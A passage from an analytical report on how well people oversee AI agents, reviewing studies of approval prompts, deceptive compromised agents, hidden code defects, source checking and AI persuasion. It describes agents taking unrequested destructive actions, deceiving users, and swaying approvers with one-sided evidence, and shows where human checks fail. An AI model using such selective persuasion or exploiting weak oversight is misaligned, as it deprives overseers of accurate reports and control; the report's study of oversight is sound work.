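People also give more permission in advance as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

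Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. It also offers other explanations, such as harder tasks and default settings that push new users towards approving each action. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. Once prompts are off, interrupting is the only way to stop an action, so more interruptions don't necessarily mean closer attention.

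The reasons for interrupting provide little information about how users handle evidence. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group (32%), users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, they stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the corrections may have come from users who had caught a false claim, but the study doesn't count those separately.

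Watching is also a weaker safeguard than approving when an action is hard to undo, because a prompt holds the action until someone answers. An engineer who is only watching would have to notice the deletion of archive-07 and stop it before it finished, with no time to look at a ticket.

The same study recommends against rules that require people to approve every action, because such rules "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Its data support the claim about friction better than the claim about safety. They show that many people stop approving each step when they can, but they don't measure how this changes the number of harmful actions.

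### Harm in manually approved sessions

Anthropic tried to measure that harm directly for its August announcement. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of automatically reviewed ones. Manual approval also did worse at every other level of severity the company tested.

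These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged in either mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual ones and 4,000 automatic ones. At the reported rates, 63 manual sessions and 96 automatic ones would contain serious harm. If the systems had flagged the same number in each mode, fewer automatic sessions than manual ones would contain serious harm.

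Automatic review was also still optional, so users chose their own mode. In March, Anthropic had warned that the automatic reviewer was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed this advice kept approving actions by hand where a mistake could do the most damage, which would raise the rate of serious harm in manual sessions even if those users were careful.

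The standing rules also complicate the comparison. If "manually approved" sessions include those of users with broad rules, some of the harmful actions may have run without a prompt. Those would be failures of the rules, not of a person reading a request. The grading model also had to judge what users had asked for, and Anthropic doesn't report checking the model's verdicts against people's.

Because Anthropic makes and sells the product and used the comparison to justify a new default, readers have reason to want the missing counts. However, the company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. The same announcement includes a controlled trial with 1,053 paid testers, which avoids the problem of users choosing their own mode. Both comparisons concern dangerous actions, so neither can show whether approvers checked the agent's evidence.

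### More output than anyone can read

Even approvers who want to check may lack the time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, studied the company's own workforce and concluded that human attention now limits what its agents can produce. They estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the results by department:

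| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share readable in a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | All |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | All |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 93% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 9% |

Nobody in engineering could read everything the agents write, because a week has only 168 hours. Nobody needs to, since much of what an agent writes never supports a decision. But checking takes much longer than reading, so a marketing employee who could read everything in 12 hours might still not have time to check the sources. Anthropic's staff probably use agents far more than most workers do, so these hours are a poor guide to other companies today.

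Agents give little help to someone who can check only a few requests and must choose which ones. One engineer in the study compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would for a bleeding finger. Hochstein attributes this to agents lacking a good model of what the engineer is doing. In response, some employees have one agent sort other agents' requests or review their output. That saves time, but the approver may then see a second agent's account of the first agent's evidence.

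Approvers with long queues also decide on older evidence. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for human input, though some of that time was spent waiting for a new instruction rather than an approval.

### How developers describe their checking

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) and found four kinds of oversight: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it works, and reviewing the result. Much of this happens before or after approval, so a developer who answers approval prompts quickly may still be careful at other stages. A later review can catch a bad code change before anyone merges it, but it comes too late to stop a payment or an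 email.

The developers found agents' code hard to review and had adopted shortcuts, such as treating test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. Relying on tests is sensible if the developer runs them or sees their output, but risky if the agent's report is the only sign that they passed.

In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's summary of the same interviews, people described using spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full review. A spot check can work fairly well when an agent makes several false claims. If two of a report's six claims are false and checking a claim always exposes the fault, checking one at random catches a false claim a third of the time, and checking two catches at least one 60% of the time. But a spot check covers only claims that are in the report, so it would miss an omission like the Dublin servers.

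Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. Most felt they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work, and they described actively supervising and validating the rest, especially when the stakes were high. The checking inequality implies that they should do this, but people may describe the care they intend to take more accurately than the care they take when busy.

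Catalan and colleagues observed four software engineers using coding assistants, in a study cited by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich. The engineers became less mentally engaged as a task went on, and they overlooked details of what the assistant had produced. Four people are too few to show how common this is, but an interview could easily miss such lapses, since people can't report details they never noticed.

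## Controlled experiments: do approvers notice when something is wrong?

In an experiment, researchers know which requests approvers should refuse because they planted the faults themselves, whereas usage figures don't show this. Most experiments with agents measure whether people notice a bad action or result. A few record whether people run a test or open a source before accepting an AI's work, which is closer to checking evidence.

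### One dangerous command per person

Anthropic reported the largest trial in its August 2026 announcement about automatic review. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one routine permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

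Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, so the unsafe approval rate was 86.4%. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The company also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed. Adding a person behind the reviewer would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. That person might do better in practice, because the reviewer would clear most routine prompts and leave fewer to read.

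Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the reviewer blocked or the testers refused in the trial. A reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%, so the 89% is hard to judge on its own. The company also doesn't publish the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was.

The testers had little to lose by approving a harmful command, because they weren't working on their own code and the test environment was disposable. L in the checking inequality is therefore close to zero for them, and even a quick look may not be worth the effort. A developer whose own production database is at risk would probably refuse more often. On the other hand, knowing that they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful. It is also unclear how much they resembled ordinary users, since they are called testers in the announcement and developers in Anthropic's chart caption.

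Giving each person a single dangerous command keeps them from becoming suspicious, but it yields only one answer per person. The result could therefore mean either that about one tester in seven reliably catches such commands or that every tester catches about one in seven of them. The difference matters to a company choosing who should approve deletions.

As with the usage comparison, Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. Favourable design choices are unlikely to explain all of the 75-percentage-point gap, but another group should repeat the trial with real projects and count false alarms.

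The trial tested only whether people notice a bad command, which testers could do by reading the prompt, without opening any record. The command to delete archive-07 looks like routine housekeeping, and the reasons to refuse it are in a log, a ticket and a backup system. Someone who would have caught every bad command in the trial could still approve the deletion.

### When bad requests are common

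Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people who don't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. One group of 34 had to allow or deny each of 18 actions, which the prompts described in plain language. Seven actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

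This group allowed 96 of the 238 out-of-scope actions (40%), less than half the unsafe approval rate in Anthropic's trial. They also allowed 94% of the actions that the task required, so they were telling the two kinds apart. Decisions took about eight seconds on average.

Some of the 96 approvals are debatable. Thirty of the 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, the unsafe approval rate is 32%.

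Bad requests made up 39% of the prompts in this group, and people who see them that often have more reason to look. But raising the share further didn't help. For another 44 people, a model screened the actions and showed them only ten, including all seven that were out of scope. They allowed 46% of the out-of-scope actions. People may also have done better than in Anthropic's trial because the session was short and the wording was plain, since understanding "read private messages" takes no technical knowledge.

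A third group set standing rules in advance, and mostly chose to have the agent ask each time. Some of them had said beforehand that the agent should never take a particular action, but when it later asked to take that action, they approved 24 of 56 requests. No real money or messages were at stake, which may have made it easier to say yes.

The prompts in this experiment described the actions accurately and cited no evidence. Like Anthropic's testers, Yan's participants only had to judge the action.

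### Agents that deceive their users

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that an attacker had turned against their users. Each of 303 participants completed three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or comparing ways to travel. The researchers compromised the agent in every task and later asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in its output. They counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

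The paper's headline figure is that 8.6% of participants perceived the deception. This covers only the 183 people who saw a single disclaimer at the start, and the published percentages fit the group sizes only if they count tasks, which makes it 47 tasks out of 549. Two other groups saw stronger warnings:

| Warning | All participants | Technical professionals | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| One disclaimer at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
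| A reminder beside every reply | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| An alert that interrupted work when output looked suspicious | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Across all three groups, people noticed something in 14.1% of tasks. The paper counts 85 of the 303 people as having perceived an attack. Far fewer could explain what was wrong, and in the disclaimer group only 2.7% identified the problem correctly.

The alerts helped most where the output was easy to check. With an alert instead of a disclaimer, the share who noticed something rose from 6% to 40% for a cover letter, but only from 8% to 15% for travel options. An alert gives people a reason to raise their estimate of q, the chance that something is wrong, but it doesn't make it easier to find out. People who saw reminders or alerts but missed the deception often trusted the agent more afterwards, because they took the warnings as a sign of a well-protected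 system.

Some of the improvement may not be real detection. An alert is itself unusual, so a participant who remembered only the alert could have answered "yes". The study also had no tasks with an honest agent, so it did not measure how often people report a problem when there is none.

Li and colleagues describe an "expert's paradox" because technical professionals were less likely than other participants to notice something wrong in all three groups. The gaps are small. If the professionals in the disclaimer group had noticed something in six more of their 207 tasks, they would have matched the others. People with a master's degree or doctorate were significantly less likely to notice something than people with less education (4.6% compared with 10.7%), but an advanced degree is not the same as expertise in the task. The evidence that expertise makes people worse at noticing problems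 is weak, though expertise clearly gave them little protection here.

Participants who said they frequently check AI output were also barely more likely to notice something than the rest (8.3% of tasks compared with 8.2%). This is another reason to be cautious about interviews in which developers describe their own habits. The rates come from the questionnaire, so they measure whether participants noticed something, not whether they opened the résumés, emails and code available during the tasks.

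### Refusals over a session

Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automatic reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat. The testers' decline looks like habituation, in which people respond less to something the more often they see it.

The announcement doesn't state whether the position of the dangerous command was random, or how many testers reached 50 prompts. If the position depended on how a session went, the later group may have included more people who clicked through quickly from the start. Some of the fall could then be due to this difference between the groups rather than to the effect of seeing many prompts.

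A genuine fall could mean that people got tired and stopped taking in what they read, as research on vigilance would predict. It could also mean that they learned to expect harmless prompts, since fifty in a row are good evidence that the next one is harmless too. Raising the stakes late in a session would help to separate these explanations, but Anthropic reports no such test.

The problem predates AI agents. Yan cites research from 2012 in which Android users overlooked or misunderstood the permissions that apps requested. Li and colleagues based their three warnings on studies of "warning fatigue", which found that users often ignore static notices. They also cite a 2009 paper by Cormac Herley on users' "rational rejection of security advice". On that view, people ignore warnings because following them takes more effort than the benefit justifies, which is consistent with the checking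 inequality for a long run of harmless prompts.

### Passing tests that miss a defect

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded how people checked an agent's work. Thirty-six programmers used a coding agent to write short Python functions, each of which had to pass a supplied test before the programmer could hand it over. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the test did not catch. The test covered only basic functionality, as the researchers had told everyone, so a pass was accurate but incomplete evidence that the code worked.

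The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%). The researchers traced how far each attempt got in two rounds of tasks:

| Step reached | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the supplied test | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
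| Fixed it, including two cases without a targeted check | 10 | 18 |

Nearly everyone checked something, but many of the checks could not have revealed the fault. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not. In 23 tasks, the programmer did only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five others, the programmer produced output that exposed the defect but didn't recognise what it meant.

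These results cast doubt on measuring approvers' care by how often they open a cited record, because over 90% of these attempts would look careful by that measure. A better measure would be whether the check could have revealed the fault, which researchers can determine only when they know what the fault is.

Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. They must have spent some of the extra five minutes on repairs, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent checking. When the defect remained, they were still usually confident that the code met every requirement, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of those 43 tasks.

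Between the rounds, participants saw the results of their first three solutions. Afterwards they checked no more often, but their checks were better targeted, and the share of defects fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because the study had no comparison group without feedback. One participant learned more about the experiment than about agents, concluding from a failure that the tasks contained traps.

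A visible failure may also make programmers more attentive, but only briefly. Some tasks contained an obvious defect that made the supplied test fail. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Expertise helped here. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. This result differs from that of *Are You Sure?*, perhaps because expertise helps people find mistakes in work they know how to do but doesn't make them suspect the agent. Checking whether a restore test ran on the right volume is mostly a matter of finding a mistake in familiar work, so expertise should help if the engineer thinks to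 look.

### Opening the sources

In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), a browser extension logged the pages that 199 people opened while answering six factual questions. A chatbot gave each person three right and three wrong answers, with links. Participants could also click a button to open a web search. They earned a small bonus for each question.

Checking depended mainly on the person. 82 people opened at least one website other than an AI tool for every one of the six questions, while 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots less were more likely to check. People were not measurably more likely to check the chatbot's wrong answers than its right ones.

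Only 1% of the non-AI pages people opened were pages the chatbot had cited. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) also found little use of citations. They asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references had the highest click rate, at about 12%. The sample is tiny, but unlike a hurried approver, these students had explicit instructions to assess accuracy.

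In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, opening more websites didn't predict more accurate answers. One likely reason is that the researchers gave the chatbot the most common misleading answer in the search results. People who searched the web would often have found the same mistake, and a second source can't reveal an error it shares with the first. Consulting another AI tool was associated with higher accuracy overall, but the association was not significant for the questions the chatbot had answered wrongly.

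Checking was more common in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), which gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions and an AI's answers, half of them wrong. Links and a search panel appeared beside each question. In the group that saw no information about the AI's uncertainty, participants reported searching the web for 57% of the wrong answers and 48% of the right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They still accepted about half of the wrong answers, roughly what they would have done by guessing, since each question had only two options. One participant who described verifying carefully and being very confident got half the questions right.

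People who open a source may still not notice that it is bad. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), people who saw references spent more time on their first search task and clicked more, but their trust was not measurably lower when some of the references were invalid. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) is slightly more encouraging. It found no significant difference in trust between answers without citations and answers with random citations that people had checked. Those people may have seen that the citations were irrelevant, or they may have checked because they already doubted the answer.

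Checking sources can still help. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people who verified sources got better at judging when to rely on an AI's answer, although some overreliance remained. The benefit presumably depends on whether the reader can understand the source and whether it settles the question. An engineer who looks at the archive-07 ticket sees immediately that it has been reopened, but a layperson reading a medical article may not be able to tell whether it supports the answer.

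### Comparing the experiments

| Experiment | Participants | What was wrong | Share caught | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command | 13.6% | Noticing |
| Yan | 34 people outside software, approving every action | Seven actions beyond the user's request | 60% | Noticing |
| Li and colleagues | 183 people who saw one disclaimer | A compromised agent in each of three tasks | 8.6% of tasks | Noticing |
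| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Defects that the supplied test missed | 39% fixed | Checking |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | 48 people who saw no uncertainty information | Four wrong medical answers | About half, as with guessing | Checking |

The share of problems caught ranges from 9% to 60% across the studies, largely because the tasks differ. Yan's participants could tell from one sentence that the agent wanted to read their messages, while in the deception study the output looked like what people had asked for. The studies also differed in the number of prompts, the stakes and the frequency of faults, so none of these percentages is a general rate at which people catch agents' mistakes.

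None of these experiments gives people an approval prompt with a false citation and logs whether they open the cited record. Researchers could run one that does, using requests like the one for archive-07. They would give engineers a mix of sound requests and requests with one fault (fabricated, misattributed, selective or stale evidence), and software would log which records the engineers opened before answering. With those logs and the refusal rate for sound requests, researchers could distinguish an engineer who refused because the test record named archive-01 from one who refuses every deletion.

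## Experiments on persuasion: how far an agent's case moves the person judging it

An agent's case can sway an approver even if every statement in it is true. Experiments on persuasion and advice measure the size of this effect. None required people to notice a dangerous action, and only a few examined how people checked the evidence an AI gave them.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

People usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). To test this, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, 2026) had 50 specialists in causal inference (working out the effect of a programme or treatment) spend about an hour using Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service. The specialists had to estimate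 how much the service raised productivity, then recommend whether to expand or end it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4% but had not defined productivity.

The analysts had to make four choices along the way, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists along with the final recommendation:

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
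| Method of comparison | How much more enrolled farms changed than others | Enrolled farms against others, with statistical adjustments |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | The full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Larger producers count for more |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. A coin flip decided which side the agent would favour for each choice and for the recommendation, and the analysts didn't know this. According to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

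On the four analytical choices, the analysts sided with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Herdagdelen and colleagues also express this as an effect of 72 percentage points, the difference between the about 86% of analysts who chose an option when the agent favoured it and the about 14% who chose it when the agent favoured the alternative.

In 77% of the choices, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

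*AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that experience, education and self-rated expertise did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. The trial had only 50 participants, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from experience, and nearly a third of the analysts had worked in analysis for two years or less.

When the analysts had to justify their choices after the task, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, while only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. This may have been honest, since someone who finds an argument convincing can give it as their own reason. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were convinced or merely went along. Either way, a company that asks approvers to type a reason for each approval may get the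 agent's reasons back.

People can also misjudge what influenced them when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the listing prices of houses. The prices swayed estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience as much as they swayed undergraduates. The students admitted this influence, but the estate agents largely denied it.

### Sound choices that add up

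Following the agent was not an error in this trial. Overreliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, and here neither option was wrong. An analyst who thinks two methods are equally good loses nothing by letting the agent pick one, and saves some time.

The trial still matters for approval because the agent persuaded people with selective evidence. It argued for one option and seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. An analyst who checked every statement the agent made would have found nothing false. The access log for archive-07 has the same problem.

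The comparison is limited because the omitted facts about archive-07 show that the deletion is a mistake, and we can't tell from the trial how many analysts would have followed a one-sided case for a clearly bad option. Some would probably have spotted the problem from their own knowledge of statistics, but an engineer who doesn't know about the Dublin servers would have no similar way to spot the mistake.

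The four choices also affected the result. 新智元 wrote in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), another Chinese news report, that each choice could move the estimated productivity gain by several percentage points. The board's threshold was only 3% to 4%. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service from the four coin flips alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

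The agent's direct attempt to sway the final recommendation had a smaller measured effect of 17 points, which was not clearly different from zero. If the agent had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. The agent also seemed to increase analysts' willingness to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate by 23 points, but that result is even less certain. A trial of 50 people can't distinguish a modest effect from none, so these results don't show that final decisions are safe from an agent's influence. The agent had also already influenced the numbers analysts were using when they made their recommendations.

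Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun, which weakens the protection registration normally gives against choosing an analysis after seeing which one works. This matters more for the borderline results than for the 72-point effect, which is too large for the choice of analysis to explain much of it. The trial also used a single task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming.

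Ordinary agents usually aren't instructed to take sides, as this one was, but they have preferences too. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it any, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. For an organisation with many analysts, a shared default like this could be worse than random preferences, which would push some analyses one way and some the other. The default pushes them all in the same direction, and the matching results could look like independent confirmation.

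### Persuasion by volume

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern political opinions. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults rate their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation. Most of them talked to a model that was trying to persuade them. The researchers varied the models' instructions. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to use other techniques, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, worked less well.

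The number of claims seemed to matter most. Across instructions, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. But the models that made the most claims tended to be less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions.

An approver would have much more to check in the most persuasive conditions, where the models made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7% were inaccurate, or between six and seven false claims. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate, or about one false claim. If each claim took three minutes to check, checking a conversation would take 66 minutes in the most persuasive conditions and 17 minutes on average.

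The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that inaccurate ones increased persuasion. A truthful agent could therefore be just as persuasive as an untruthful one if it had enough claims to make.

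The same experiments are relevant to the concern that training agents on people's approvals will teach them to win approval. The researchers trained a model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to choose among replies from two open models. Persuasion rose by 2.3 points and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. The loss of accuracy was small, but it occurred even though the researchers had not selected for it. They selected replies for their effect on political opinions, so training on approvals of real actions might have a larger or smaller effect.

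*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters each had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn bonuses for changing minds, but the AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54.

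To test whether this volume explained the difference, the researchers limited an AI to replies about as long and as slow as the debaters'. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had had further coaching. The limit changed the speed and length of replies as well as the number of claims, so the experiment can't fully separate these causes.

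Listeners were poor at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. These are impressions from a conversation, so they don't show how well listeners would spot inaccuracies if they opened the original sources.

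An agent's approval request could be less persuasive than a political chat because most requests are a short block of text, and in the 2025 experiments conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message. But an engineer who asks the agent to defend its request, instead of opening the ticket, turns the request into a conversation. A request could also be more persuasive, because political opinions are often tied to values and loyalties, while few people have strong feelings about a storage volume.

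A later survey found that the AI's effect on opinions had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months. This is reassuring for elections but not for approvals, because the persuasion needs to last only until the person approves the action. Persuasion can also immediately change what people do. When participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

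Most of these conversations were about opinions, which can't be wrong in the way a claim about a backup can. In an experiment described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), Sabour, Liu and colleagues instead gave 233 people everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, each with one option designed to be best and three worse ones. Some of the AI advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option.

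Those advisers shifted preferences towards worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and up to 20 in emotional ones. Even so, 87% of people who received misleading financial advice called the adviser helpful, as did 79% of those whose adviser also used established influence tactics. The figure for the neutral adviser was 98%. Approvers' satisfaction with an agent is therefore weak evidence that its justifications are sound.

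### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Early experiments cast doubt on whether an agent's reasons help people spot its mistakes, though a bad argument can reveal a bad conclusion. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answers, whether they were right or wrong. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people relied less on wrong answers if the system made them think first, for example by delaying the explanation. But they also relied less on right answers, and they did best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

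In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed that explanations had failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. For instance, someone answering a question about a passage could read either the passage or the AI's account of it. People had little to gain from the explanation, so they often accepted the AI's answer without checking.

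Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers. In harder mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone, people who got explanations accepted fewer wrong answers. The benefit was larger when the explanation was easier to understand. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money.

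The checking inequality predicts this result, because a clearer explanation makes checking easier and a larger reward raises the loss from skipping a check. The result also gives more reason for hope than accounts based on limited attention, since it suggests that people will check more if checking becomes worth the effort.

But an agent's justification usually explains the action without making it easier to check. Someone in a maze can compare a suggested route with the walls in front of them, but the engineer can't check the archive-07 request that way because the evidence is in other systems. The agent could describe that evidence more clearly and at greater length without saving the engineer any time, and a better description might even make the engineer less inclined to look at the evidence itself.

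Studies of doctors fit this pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. This may be because the clinicians still had to work out the whole diagnosis to tell whether an explanation was wrong. Umerenkov and colleagues found that a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, even though they contained a nontrivial number of errors.

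*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises an earlier review of decision support in medicine, which also found that wrong advice led people into errors. In that review, the effect depended partly on how the system presented its advice and how much effort users put into verifying it.

Skill does not always protect people from a machine's mistakes. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without computer assistance. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the tool. Six is a small group, but the result gives reason not to assume that the best experts are the safest approvers.

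*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) gives a more favourable picture of experts. Twenty professionals used the same agent on a data-science test that a large US company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more got further through the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the work into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, but they completed less of the test.

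This is consistent with the farming cooperative trial, where expertise had no reliable effect. The job test included invalid solutions that an expert could recognise, while the analysts in the trial chose between two valid methods. An approver's expertise should therefore help more with a botched restore test than with a sound but one-sided argument.

### Doctors who examined the sources

Unlike most advice experiments, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) made people look at the evidence. The researchers built CORA, an agent that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers questions with citations. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer and sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and could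 change their own answer.

The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The citations were useful, because CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most doctors who rated it found at least one source supportive, and on 65.8% of the others. But they also made its mistakes more convincing. When a doctor had the right answer and CORA had the wrong one, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

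Those groups are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign which answers had apparent support. A doctor who already found CORA's answer plausible may have rated its sources more generously. The wrong answers with convincing sources may also have come from harder questions. So the study can't show how much the citations themselves changed the doctors' minds.

It does show the limits of checking whether a source supports a claim. These doctors had instructions to judge the sources separately from whether they believed the answer, so they gave the evidence more attention than most approvers would. They still gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported CORA's wrong one. In such cases, the reader may have misunderstood the source, or the source may really support the claim but be contradicted by better evidence. A reader can discover the second problem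 only by looking beyond the cited page.

### Following an agent that is usually right

Following the agent's advice may still have been sensible, since the analysts who used it produced better work by some measures. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 6% of their analyses, compared with 55% of those done without AI, and a median time of 65 minutes instead of 90. According to 新智元, only 11 analysts worked without the agent, and they had chosen to do so, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But the gap is large enough that the agent probably helped somewhat.

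The study of doctors allows a closer look, because its published counts can be split according to whether CORA was right:

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Doctors right on their own | Doctors right after seeing CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

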